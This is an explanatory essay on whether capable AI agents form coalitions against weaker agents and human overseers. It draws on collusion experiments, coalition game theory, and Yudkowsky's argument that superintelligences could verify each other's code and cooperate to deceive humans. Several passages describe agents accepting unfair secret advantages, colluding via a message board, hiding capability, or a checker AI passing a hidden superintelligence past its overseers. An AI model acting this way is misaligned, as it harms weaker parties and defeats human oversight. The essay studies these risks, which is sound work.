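# Do the Most Capable AI Agents Form Coalitions Against Weaker Agents and Overseers?

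## What the question asks and what would answer it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes actions as well as answering questions. It reads a description of its situation, uses a tool or sends a message, reads the result and repeats the process. The first agents mostly worked alone for one user. Many now work alongside other people's agents, which often run on a different company's model. Retailers already have to decide whether to let agents into their shops. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon banned Meta's assistant Muse while Shopify welcomed it.

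Interacting agents usually differ in ability, because some run on the newest and most expensive model and others on a small or old one. A group of such agents is a mixed population. The worry is that its most capable members may find one another and act together against the interests of the weaker agents or of the people and systems that supervise the agents.

The AI Village is a mixed population of agents that anyone can watch. The research group AI Digest has run it since April 2025, putting agents from rival developers into a shared group chat, giving each one its own computer with internet access, and setting them goals such as organising a park cleanup or selling merchandise. It began with four agents running two hours a day. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Binksmith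 explains in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers usually split the chat into two rooms. The #best room holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and the #rest room holds the other agents.

People put the strong models in the same room, so the fact that they talk mostly to each other doesn't show that strong models seek each other out. Someone who read the logs without knowing how the models were placed might conclude that they do.

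### Four claims in one

The question "Do the most capable agents form coalitions against the rest?" combines four claims, and any of them can be true while another is false.

1. Recognition: a capable agent can tell that another agent is capable.
2. Preference: when capable agents can choose their partners, they choose each other more often than chance would produce. (Preference here means a pattern in choices. It needs no inner liking.)
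3. Joint action: capable agents that have paired up then coordinate what they do.
4. Cost: somebody outside the pair ends up worse off because of it.

Real experiments pull these apart. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered models in four-player games a secret advantage that would work only if a partner of their choosing agreed to share it. When the advantage was a private strategic hint, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted every offer and named Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude turned down every invitation. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers ended in a working alliance, so there was a very strong preference and almost no joint action. (Whether GPT-4.1 picked Claude for its ability, its name or something else, the 97% can't tell us.)

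Recognition can also be harmless. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. One agent mentioned that it was Claude and wanted to buy itself a present, 19 ping-pong balls, and the selling agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". The seller recognized the buyer as another Claude only after the buyer had said so, so the exchange isn't evidence that agents can recognize strength.

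The claims depend on each other. An agent that doesn't know which of its neighbours are strong can hardly favour the strong ones on purpose. It could still favour them by accident if it relies on something that correlates with strength, such as a famous developer's name. A strong-strong coalition in the full sense requires members to join partly because of capability, act together, and leave others worse off. Most experiments test one of these conditions.

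### Cooperation, coalition, collusion

Cooperation is any joint action for shared benefit. A coalition is a subset of agents that coordinate their actions for joint gain. For example, two agents that divide up a coding job form a harmless coalition. Some authors define coalitions as harmful. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents that are supposed to pursue a common objective, defines a coalition as a subset that steers the group away from that objective. It is clearer to keep "coalition" neutral and use "collusion" when the coordination is harmful.

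How much harm, and to whom? The standard formal answer comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). They work with partially observable stochastic games: several players act step by step in a world that changes partly by chance, each player sees only part of it, and each collects rewards. A policy is a player's rule for what to do given what it has seen. Write π for the policies the players follow when each plays independently, and π′ for the policies they follow when a group C coordinates. Write U for the total reward a player can expect. In the form that Zeng and Rudzicz use, C colludes when

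- U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every member j of C, and
- U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every player i outside C.

Suppose four traders expect to earn 10 each when they trade independently. If two of them start to coordinate and the expected earnings become 14, 14, 7 and 7, the pair is colluding at the others' expense. If the expected earnings instead become 14, 14, 10 and 10, the pair has created value without taking any from the others.

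The definition requires neither secrecy nor intention. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Foxabbott and colleagues dropped secrecy because the victims lose either way, and intention because they didn't want to assume that artificial systems have any. The same paper argues that the definition still depends on intention, because writing down U requires knowing exactly what each agent is trying to achieve. In a card game, one can use the points. For a language model negotiating by email on a customer's behalf, there is no such number, and no record of how the deal would have gone under independent play unless somebody runs that version too. So the definition works best in games and simulated markets, where an experimenter can run both versions and compare them.

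Other definitions do require secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as two or more agents secretly coordinating in ways that depart from the system designer's rules, to their own benefit and at others' expense. Secrecy is a good warning sign, since agents that people can still switch off have a reason to hide. But it is neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion, as two examples from the discussion around *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, show. A group of agents at OpenAI coordinated through a message board and rarely tried to hide it from humans, yet nearly everyone who described the incident called it collusion. Friends who plan a surprise party keep it secret from the guest of honor, and nobody calls that collusion, although the post's author allows an exception if the guest hated the party.

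The post also describes an awkward case for the utility-based definition. An AI agent tries to hack a data centre, a second AI that monitors it notices and tells a human, and the human shuts the hacker down. The monitor and the human are better off and the hacker is worse off, so both inequalities hold and, read literally, the definition counts the monitor as having colluded.

To count as collusion, the coordination must also be unintended under the rules or by the agents' principals (the people they work for). The monitor is then not colluding, because reporting hackers is its job. With this condition, no one can identify collusion from the payoffs alone, because it also depends on what people wanted from the system. The post treats this as unavoidable and notes that a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues settles for "undesirable cooperation". That seems right, and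 it causes little difficulty in practice because experimenters nearly always know the rules of their own game.

Collusion is explicit when it involves messages and tacit when each agent only reacts to what the others do. For example, two sellers collude tacitly when both keep prices high because each has learned that if it cuts its price, the other will too.

### What makes an agent strong

Capability is how well an agent performs across tasks. Most of it comes from the underlying model, and *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines strong agents as those that run on high-performance models and weak agents as those that run on limited ones. Researchers usually measure capability by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. When scores are missing or can't be compared, they use a model's size (the number of adjustable values in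 its network) or its version instead.

Model size and version number are both rough measures of capability. Developers often don't disclose the sizes of their commercial models. Version numbers can mislead, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 share one even though Opus was Anthropic's frontier model and Haiku its smallest when it ran *Project Deal*. Even the Village's #best room is only an approximation, because one company's second-best model may well be stronger than another company's best and still be in #rest.

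An agent's capability can also depend on its scaffold, the software around the model that feeds it information and carries out its actions. AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different general-purpose scaffold for four months and noticed no major difference. But Binksmith notes that models play Pokémon much better with tools made for the game, so a weaker model with the right tools could beat a stronger one without them. Ability also varies by task. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the Village's agents, cannot process images, so it sometimes asks other agents to do jobs that need a graphical screen. A log of who works with whom would show DeepSeek seeking out agents that can process images, but only because it needs help with these jobs.

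Ranking agents inaccurately by ability mostly hides effects. If an experimenter ranks agents by size and size tracks ability poorly, some pairs of strong agents will be misclassified, making any pattern harder to detect. A null result from a study that ranks agents by size or version is therefore weaker evidence against coalitions than it appears.

### How many strong pairs chance would produce

Strong agents will sometimes pair up by chance, so any count of strong-strong alliances has to be compared with the number expected by chance. For example, six agents, two of them strong, can form 15 different pairs. One pair is strong-strong, eight are mixed and six are weak-weak. If alliances form at random, one in 15 will be strong-strong, so 60 alliances should contain about four.

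The count also varies by chance around that figure. With 60 independent random alliances, eight or more strong-strong pairs would occur about 4.5% of the time, so a count of six or seven is weak evidence. Alliances within one game are rarely independent, because agents that paired once tend to pair again. Researchers handle this with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "strong" and "weak" many times to see how often chance produces a count at least as high as the real one.

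The baseline of four also assumes that all agents are equally willing to ally. Suppose strong agents agree to alliances twice as often as weak ones, whoever the partner is. Because both agents must agree, a strong-strong pair is then four times as likely to form as a weak-weak pair.

| Kind of pair | Possible pairs | Expected in 60 alliances, all equally ready | Expected in 60 alliances, strong agents twice as ready |
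|---|---|---|---|
| Strong-strong | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Strong-weak | 8 | 32 | 37 |
| Weak-weak | 6 | 24 | 14 |

The strong-strong count more than doubles even though no agent prefers one partner over another. The same numbers would result if every agent, including the weak ones, found strong partners twice as attractive. The middle row distinguishes both cases from one in which strong agents prefer each other, because that preference would make mixed pairs rarer, and here they become more common.

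### Other ways to get the same pattern

Ten of the twelve models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted both kinds of secret advantage at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described the advantage as unfair to the other players. When models accept offers this readily, an alliance between two strong ones is unsurprising. It is more informative to see which partner a model picks from several candidates and whether it turns down weak ones.

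Kinship is harder to rule out. Two strong agents may come from the same developer, or be two copies of the same model with identical weights (the learned values that fix a model's behaviour). If two copies of Claude side with each other against a weaker model from another developer, the reason could be that both are strong or that both are Claude. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it includes strong agents from different developers and, ideally, a weak agent from one of those developers. *Project Deal* used only Claude models, so it could not have separated them.

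*Project Deal* clearly shows lone exploitation, in which a strong agent profits from weaker ones without any ally. In two of its four parallel markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. When Opus sold to Haiku the average price was $24.18, against $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. Opus's stronger bargaining is enough to explain that gap, since it gives less away as a buyer, and each agent was haggling for its own person. The prices could also fit strong agents going easy on each other, but they don't require it. The losers didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and of Haiku deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale whose midpoint was fair to both sides. Unequal bargaining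 alone should lead the strong to gain and the weak to lose, so such outcomes count towards a coalition only if the strong did better together than each would have done separately.

The remaining rival explanation is that models behave similarly without coordinating, and this problem grows as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company, and pairs in which both were accurate agreed most. None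 of these models was in contact with any other, so the agreement did not come from coordination.

Two similar models in the same market may undercut the same weak rival in the same week, each for its own reasons, which would look planned. Similarity can also distort the choice of partners. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. A strong agent that favours models like itself would therefore tend to end up with strong partners, even if it never assessed their strength.

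Researchers use the word "coordinate" loosely here. *Machine Spirits* (2026) ran a simulated asset market with six agents on six different models and found that an error common to all of them made up 41% of the average agent's squared prediction error. The paper describes this as agents coordinating to a certain extent. But six forecasters who watch the same prices can all be wrong in the same direction without reacting to each other. A coalition differs from a group of similar agents because its members' behaviour depends on each other. If you change what one member does and keep everything else the other member sees the same, the other's behaviour changes too.

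## When the strong ally in theories of coalitions

Social scientists studied coalitions long before there were AI agents. Their best-known result is that when allies' strengths add up and any two of three players can beat the third, the two weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. This goes against the idea that the strong side with each other.

Three players, called Four, Three and Two, have weights of 4, 3 and 2. The weights could stand for votes, soldiers or anything else players can pool. A group wins a prize of 100 points if its combined weight reaches a threshold, which game theorists call the quota. If the quota is 5, no player can win alone, but any two can win together.

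In *A Theory of Coalitions in the Triad* (1956), the sociologist Theodore Caplow analysed cases like this by assuming that a stronger player controls a weaker one, that allies add their strengths, and that each player wants to control as many others as possible. Shenoy (1978), in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games*, used these assumptions to count whom each player would control. If Three joins Four, Three controls Two but Four controls Three. If Three joins Two, Three controls Two because it is the stronger partner, and Four because the allies' combined strength of 5 beats 4. So Three wants Two as an ally and has no reason to want Four. Two controls exactly one player whichever ally it picks, and Four would be happy with either. Caplow therefore predicted that Two would ally with either Three or Four, and that the two strongest players, Four and Three, would not ally with each other.

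Another sociologist, William Gamson, made a more precise prediction in *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961). He proposed that players expect each ally to demand a share of the prize in proportion to what that ally contributes, which makes the shares easy to compute.

| Alliance | Four gets | Three gets | Two gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four and Three | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| Four and Two | 67 | 0 | 33 |
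| Three and Two | 0 | 60 | 40 |

Four would do best with Two, but Two and Three would each do best with the other, so Two and Three ally and Four gets nothing. In general, Gamson expected players to favour the winning coalition with the smallest total weight, which is why his theory is called minimum-resource theory.

The political scientist William Riker reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) concerns contests in which the winners gain only what the losers lose. Every unnecessary member of a winning coalition takes a share of those gains, so coalitions should be just big enough to win. The winning coalition with the least total weight is again Three with Two.

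### What people did

Vinacke and Arkoff tested Caplow's theory in *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957). Three people raced around a simplified pachisi board, and the first one home won 100 points. The experimenter rolled a die for everyone, and each player moved by the number rolled times their own weight. Because they all used the same roll, the heavier side always won. At any point two players could ally by agreeing how to split the prize. Allies pooled the spaces they had covered, moved with their combined weight, and stayed allied until the game ended.

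In the 90 games with weights 4, 3 and 2, Three and Two allied in 59, Four and Two in 20, and Four and Three in nine. Nobody allied in the other two. If the 88 alliances had formed at random, Four and Three would have allied about 29 times. When the weights were 2, 2 and 1, the two stronger players also allied in only 15 of 90 games, and one of them allied with the weakest player in 64. When one player had weight 3 and the others 1 each, no alliance could change the result, but players still formed one in 28 games.

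Cole (1970), in *Uelative Conflict* (a coinage from "duel"), tested whether weak players ally because they expect shares proportional to strength, by having the rules fix the split instead of letting players bargain. Players fought three-way duels with unequal strengths, such as 8, 6 and 4, and any two who allied were sure to win. When the prize was split in proportion to strength, the two weaker players formed 107 of the 113 alliances. Under an equal split, the two weakest formed 75 of 145 and the two strongest formed 42, close to the 48 expected by chance. Much of the aversion to strong partners therefore came from the larger share they would take. Cole also noted that players who were free to bargain, as in Vinacke and Arkoff's game, chose weak pairs much less consistently than players under the forced proportional split, so they probably didn't firmly expect proportional shares.

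The weights can also mislead people. With a quota of 5, Four is no more useful as an ally than Two, because any pair wins. De Young reports in *Effect of Knowledge of Reward and Imposed Divisibility of Reward* that players in such games commonly approach the weaker of their two possible partners first, then spread later approaches more evenly. The leading explanation was that they soon realised any pair wins, though De Young considered others, such as players turning against whoever was ahead on points. If the leading explanation is right, a more capable player should see sooner that the weights don't matter. That would weaken its preference for weak allies without giving it a reason to prefer strong ones.

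A shared opponent has a larger effect. In *Intra-Group Power Relations, Strategy, and Decisions in Inter-Triad Competition*, Vinacke (1963) had 40 groups of three compete, one group against another, at guessing the answers to multiplications and at a matching game. Members had unequal votes on what their group should do and how to divide half of the winnings. They nearly always decided by consensus, and they ignored the vote weights so thoroughly that the experimenters had to keep reminding them. In the earlier board game, only two of 30 male groups had ever formed an alliance of all three members. Vinacke pointed out that nobody in the new games could earn anything unless their whole group won, which gave them little reason to fight each other. The same could apply to AI agents that share an overseer. If all of them gain from evading it, a coalition of all the agents is at least as plausible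 as a coalition of the strongest.

### Raising the quota

The weak pair's advantage disappears when the quota rises to 7. Four and Three can still win together, since 4 + 3 = 7, but Four and Two have only 6, and Three and Two have only 5. Game theorists would now call Two a dummy, because its help never turns a losing group into a winning one.

The Shapley value measures this change in power. In its calculation, players join a group one at a time, and the whole prize goes to the player whose arrival first makes the group a winner. A player's Shapley value is its average share over all possible orders of arrival. Three players can arrive in six orders. With a quota of 5, the second to arrive always completes a winning group. Each player comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a value of one third, and Four's extra weight gives it no extra power. With a quota of 7, the group wins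 only once both Four and Three have arrived, so whichever of them comes later gets the prize. Each comes later in three orders, so Four and Three each have a value of one half and the remaining player has a value of zero.

The core is the set of ways to divide the prize so that no group would do better by leaving and winning on its own. With a quota of 5, the core is empty. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair would have to hold at least 100 points between them. Adding up the three pairs gives at least 300, which counts each player's points twice, so the players would need at least 150 points and there are only 100. Someone can therefore always make a better offer. If Three and Two agree on 60 and 40, Four can offer Two 50. Three now has nothing and can offer Four 60, which beats the 50 Four was about to keep.

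With a quota of 7, the core is not empty. Four and Three can win together without Two, so a split of the 100 points is stable if and only if Two gets nothing.

| Quota | Groups that win | Lightest winning group | Shapley values of Four, Three and Two | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any pair, or all three | Three and Two | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Empty |
| 6 | Four with either other, or all three | Four and Two | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Four takes everything |
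| 7 | Four and Three, or all three | Four and Three | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Any split between Four and Three |
| 8 or 9 | All three only | All three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Any split |

The strong pair is the lightest winning group only when the quota is 7. At 6, Four can win with Two and would give it a smaller share than Three would get. At 8, the strong pair needs Two's help, and Two becomes as powerful as the others. So a high threshold favours the strong only if strong combinations can reach it and weaker ones can't. For AI agents, an example would be a well-defended system that the two best agents could break into together but no other pair could.

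Gamson's firm prediction that Three and Two will ally is consistent with an empty core, because Gamson assumes fixed shares and the core is empty when players can bargain over them. Shenoy proved that if shares must be proportional to weight, the arrangements that no group wants to leave are exactly those containing a lightest winning coalition. Four can't outbid Three for Two's support, because the rule fixes what Four may offer. Without that rule, Three and Two are likely to ally, but their alliance isn't secure.

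### When allies can turn on each other

A rule in the board game made alliances permanent. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies what happens without such a rule. In its model, a group with enough of the total power can expel everyone else and divide the prize among its members in proportion to their power. Some of those members may then have enough power to expel the rest, and this can repeat. Expelled players can't come back, and nobody can make a binding promise.

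Suppose a group needs more than half of the remaining power to expel the others. Three and Two can expel Four, since they have 5 of the 9 units. But Three would then have 3 of the remaining 5 and could expel Two. Two can foresee this, so it won't join. Any pair of unequal players has the same problem, because the stronger one has most of the pair's power. All three players therefore stay together.

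If the requirement rises to more than 60% of the power, Four and Three can expel Two, because together they have 7 of 9 units, or 78%. Four then has 4 of 7, or 57%, which isn't enough to expel Three, so both keep a larger share than before. The other pairs fail. Four and Two could expel Three, but Four would then have 67% and could expel Two. Three and Two have only 56% and can't expel anybody. With weights 4, 3 and 2, the strong pair is the only pair that can be stable in this model, and it is stable for any requirement from about 57% to 78%. Four and Three are strong enough together to expel Two, and close enough in strength that neither can then expel the other.

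With four players and simple majority rule, either the strongest or the weakest player can be expelled. When the powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10, Acemoglu and colleagues show that the three weakest expel the strongest. The strongest has more power than any two of the others combined, so no two of them can safely form a group of three with it. When the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest expel the weakest, because the player with 10 can't dominate the other two, who have 11 together. A player can therefore lose by being too strong, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that people might give up weapons to become acceptable allies. An AI agent could have a similar reason to hide some of its ability.

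In Cole's duels, players formed alliances more readily and found strong partners more attractive when they were protected from betrayal. With strengths of 9, 6 and 3, they formed 59 alliances when partners had to keep the peace until the end of the game, but seven when partners could attack each other after eliminating the third player. Players tended to approach the opponent who could do them the least damage if a partner might attack them later, and the one who would be most dangerous as an enemy if a partner could not. Both tendencies were clear for two of the three sets of unequal strengths that Cole compared, and weaker for the third.

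Cole also tested an older prediction that strength is a handicap in a three-way duel. The economist Martin Shubik had imagined three fighters who hit 80%, 70% and 60% of the time and always attack the more dangerous opponent. Averaged over every order of attack, their chances of survival are 26%, 49% and 82%, so the most accurate fighter is the most likely to die. In Cole's data, however, only a player strong enough to beat the other two combined had a significantly better chance of surviving than the others.

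### What makes a strong partner worth having

In all these games the prize is the same whoever wins it, so a strong partner helps a group reach the quota but otherwise just takes a larger share. That changes if the prize grows with the winners' skill. Suppose each pair earns the product of its weights, so that Four and Three earn 12, Four and Two earn 8, and Three and Two earn 6. Even if partners split their earnings in proportion to weight, Four gets 6.9 with Three and 5.3 with Two, while Three gets 5.1 with Four and 3.6 with Two. Four and Three therefore choose each other and leave Two out.

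A strong partner is valuable when the gains multiply, because its skill then makes the other partner's skill more productive. If each pair earned only the sum of its weights and split it proportionally, every player would get back its own weight, whoever its partner was. Two good programmers who can build something together that neither could build alone make each other more productive in this way, but two sellers who each serve their own customers may not.

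Difficulty in working together can have the same effect. In the earlier example with a fixed prize of 100 and a quota of 5, Three gets 60 points with Two and 43 with Four. But Three may lose more points working with Two than with Four if Two misunderstands plans or makes mistakes that Three has to fix. If this extra loss is at least 18 points, Three will prefer Four. Four gets 67 points with Two and 57 with Three, so an extra loss of about 10 points from working with Two is enough for it to prefer Three. Capable agents might lose fewer points working with each other if they understand each other's plans easily, or if they can read each other's code and check what the other will do.

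Finally, the strong pair must be able to share what it wins. Under a quota of 5, Four can avoid exclusion by offering Three 61 points, one more than Three would get with Two. Four then keeps 39 instead of getting nothing. But this works only if the prize can be divided and Three can trust the offer. If only one agent can hold the prize, as with sole control of an account, Four can offer Three only a promise of a later favour.

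These conditions can conflict. For example, large sellers may form a price-fixing cartel without the small ones, but the small ones can then undercut them. Strong agents are most likely to ally with each other when weaker agents can neither win on their own nor spoil the result, and when skill increases both the prize and the chance of winning it.

### Coalitions among primates

Monkeys and apes form both kinds of alliance. The primatologist Bernard Chapais distinguished conservative alliances, in which two animals join against a lower-ranking one, from revolutionary ones, in which both partners rank below their target. Conservative alliances are the closest animal parallel to strong-strong coalitions, and they help high-ranking animals keep their positions.

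*A Model for Leveling Coalitions among Primate Males* (Pandit and van Schaik, 2003) analysed alliances of lower-ranking males that reduce a higher-ranking male's mating advantage. Such an alliance must be feasible, meaning the partners together are strong enough to beat their target, and profitable, meaning each partner gains more than it loses by fighting.

The two conditions help explain why alliances of the weak and alliances of the strong face different obstacles. Four usually has plenty worth taking, but it is hard for Three and Two to beat, and they couldn't beat it if it had weight 6. Four and Three can beat Two easily, but Two may have too little to justify a fight. An alliance of the strong makes more sense when the weak have something valuable or might become stronger.

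*Coalition Formation: A Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2007) models contests among three animals of varying strength. In the model, an animal's decision to seek an ally depends partly on what it must give up to form an alliance and on whether partners are stronger together than the sum of their separate strengths. Caplow had assumed that strengths only add. If two strong animals fight especially well together, they can win contests they would lose under Caplow's assumption.

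### Language models choosing teammates

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies coalition theory directly to language models. It treats the choice of teammates as a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. Each agent has scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's score for each skill is its best member's score, and the group's value is the average of those three scores minus a coordination penalty that rises with the number of members. The members divide that value equally.

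This set-up can drive strong agents away from weak ones. In one example from the paper, there is only one skill, on which a strong agent scores 1 and a weak one 0.4. After coordination costs, the strong agent is worth 0.85 alone and the weak one 0.25. Together they are worth 0.63, or about 0.32 each. The weak agent wants to join and the strong one wants to leave, so no arrangement satisfies both. The strong agent doesn't look for a strong ally either, because a second agent with the same score would add nothing to the group and take half its value. In this model, agents are useful to each other when they are good at different things.

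The paper's main question is whether agents settle into Nash-stable groups, where no agent would rather move to another group or work alone. The paper proves that such groups exist under four conditions.

- For any agent, two possible groups are either worth exactly the same or differ by at least some fixed gap.
- When an agent moves to improve its own share, the total value of all the groups also rises.
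- Replacing a member with one who is at least as good at everything never makes a group worse.
- The agents' errors in judging groups are smaller than half the gap.

The models in the study don't meet the last condition. Guo and colleagues estimated the models' errors at 0.14 to 0.22, which is larger than half the gap (about 0.04). They therefore derived a second result, a minimum probability of stability based on how consistently an agent makes the same choice when asked again. In their main experiment, that minimum was 35%.

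The experiment used six agents, two running on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. For each of 200 questions, the agents took turns deciding whether to change groups, for up to 30 rounds. When the researchers only asked the agents for their preference, 41.8% of the runs ended in stable groups. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%. A prompt that made them compare skills, estimate each group's value and consider coordination costs raised it to 73.2%.

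The researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so those percentages measure whether the agents were content with their groups, not whether they chose well. By the paper's formula and scores, every agent is worth at least 0.51 alone, and no agent can get more than about 0.19 in a pair. All six should therefore have worked alone, but the average group had 2.1 members. The models either judged the groups by something other than the formula or judged them badly.

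Mixed teams answered more questions correctly than teams built from a single model, scoring 0.81 against 0.68 to 0.76. This fits the idea that agents gain from partners with different strengths, but it concerns teams working on a shared task. A hedonic game cannot model attacks on outsiders, because an agent's payoff depends only on its own group. The best-performing prompt also told each agent its own scores and the combined scores of the groups it could join, so the agents did not have to work out who was strong.

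## The argument that very capable AIs would side with one another

In coalition theory, many alliances fail because the partners can't trust each other. The best-known argument that powerful AIs would side with one another is that, unlike people, they could solve this problem by checking each other's code.

The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a list of 43 points on why advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In two of them, he responds to the common hope that people could stay safe by having AIs with different goals check each other.

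In one example, an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks designs from an AI that secretly wants to make staples. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, both AIs gain by deceiving the people in charge. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. Yudkowsky adds that a human-level intelligence couldn't verify the commitment. In a simpler version, the designer hides in its design the code for a new superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that would divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker would notice this code, but a human wouldn't.

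Yudkowsky expects the same with larger numbers. In a world of 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, the obvious outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". The argument has four premises:

1. Sufficiently advanced AIs can reason about each other's code well enough to predict what the other will do.
2. AIs that can do this can make agreements that each has good reason to rely on.
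3. Humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences, so they can't take part.
4. The AIs want things that they can get more of by leaving humans out.

Much of the rest of *AGI Ruin* supports the last premise by arguing that people won't manage to give such systems goals that include human welfare. The coalition argument also applies to weaker AIs, since an agent that can't understand the strong agents' code is in the same position as a human. It therefore predicts a strong-strong coalition in the full sense, which only agents able to read the others' code can join.

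### Programs that read each other's code

The theory behind the second premise uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting, so two self-interested players who meet once will both defect and get 1 point each.

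In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. A program can then cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once.

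This program needs full access to the other's code but hardly any ability, because comparing two files is easy. Two copies of a very simple program can cooperate this way as well as two copies of a very capable one. But the program defects against any program that isn't an exact copy. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect.

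In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted programs that could cooperate without being identical. (Yudkowsky was also a co-author, and Paul Christiano later disagreed with much of *AGI Ruin*.) Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

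Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles it. If a formal system can prove "□P implies P", where □P means "there is a proof of P", then it can also prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

- By FairBot's definition, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
- A proof of "A and B" would also provide a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies "A and B".
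- By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains the key step: if a proof of cooperation exists, FairBot's condition holds and it cooperates. FairBots can recognise each other this way even if they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, however simple that program is. Barasz and colleagues saw this as a waste, because FairBot could defect and get 4. They designed PrudentBot, which adds a second test. Before cooperating, it must also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally.

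PrudentBot is the closest formal match to Yudkowsky's claim about humans. People who can't check an AI's code can choose whether to trust it, but they can't make that choice depend on a proof about what it will do. PrudentBot would exploit those who trusted it and defect against the rest. FairBot would cooperate with a simple partner if it could prove that the partner would cooperate. So whether strong agents exclude weak ones depends on which rule they follow as well as on who can read code.

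Any real program must also give up searching for a proof at some point. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like theirs can fail against opponents that are complicated enough. As two AIs become more capable, they may get better at reading code but also become harder to read, so it isn't clear that verification gets easier.

Instead of proving what the other program will do, a program can simulate it. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does against it. If that probability is 1%, the chain of simulations stops after about 100 steps on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's solutions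 "very brittle" and favour simulation partly because it responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents may not need to see each other's code to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) studied agents that receive only a number showing how different they are from each other. In their simplest example, each agent has a threshold and cooperates if the number is at or below it. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

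If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3 points each. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.8, hoping to defect more often. Its agent now defects 40% of the time, which adds 0.4 points to its score. But the agents have also become less similar, so the other one defects 20% of the time, which lowers the first player's score by 0.6 points. The first player ends up with 2.8 points, so it would have done better to keep its threshold at 1.

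Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a suitable signal of how similar the agents are, even one with only two values, can sustain every outcome that full access to each other's code can. The agents must be able to trust the signal, for example because a mediator provides it or because they can see that both came from the same code base.

In the same paper, researchers tested whether small neural networks would learn to cooperate this way in a harder version of the game, where mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. Similarity made cooperation possible, but the networks needed deliberate training to achieve it. When each network simply learned the best response to the other, all 26 runs ended in roughly mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation,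 and the average score over all 28 was about −2.8. These networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but quickly became less cooperative once they began training against each other.

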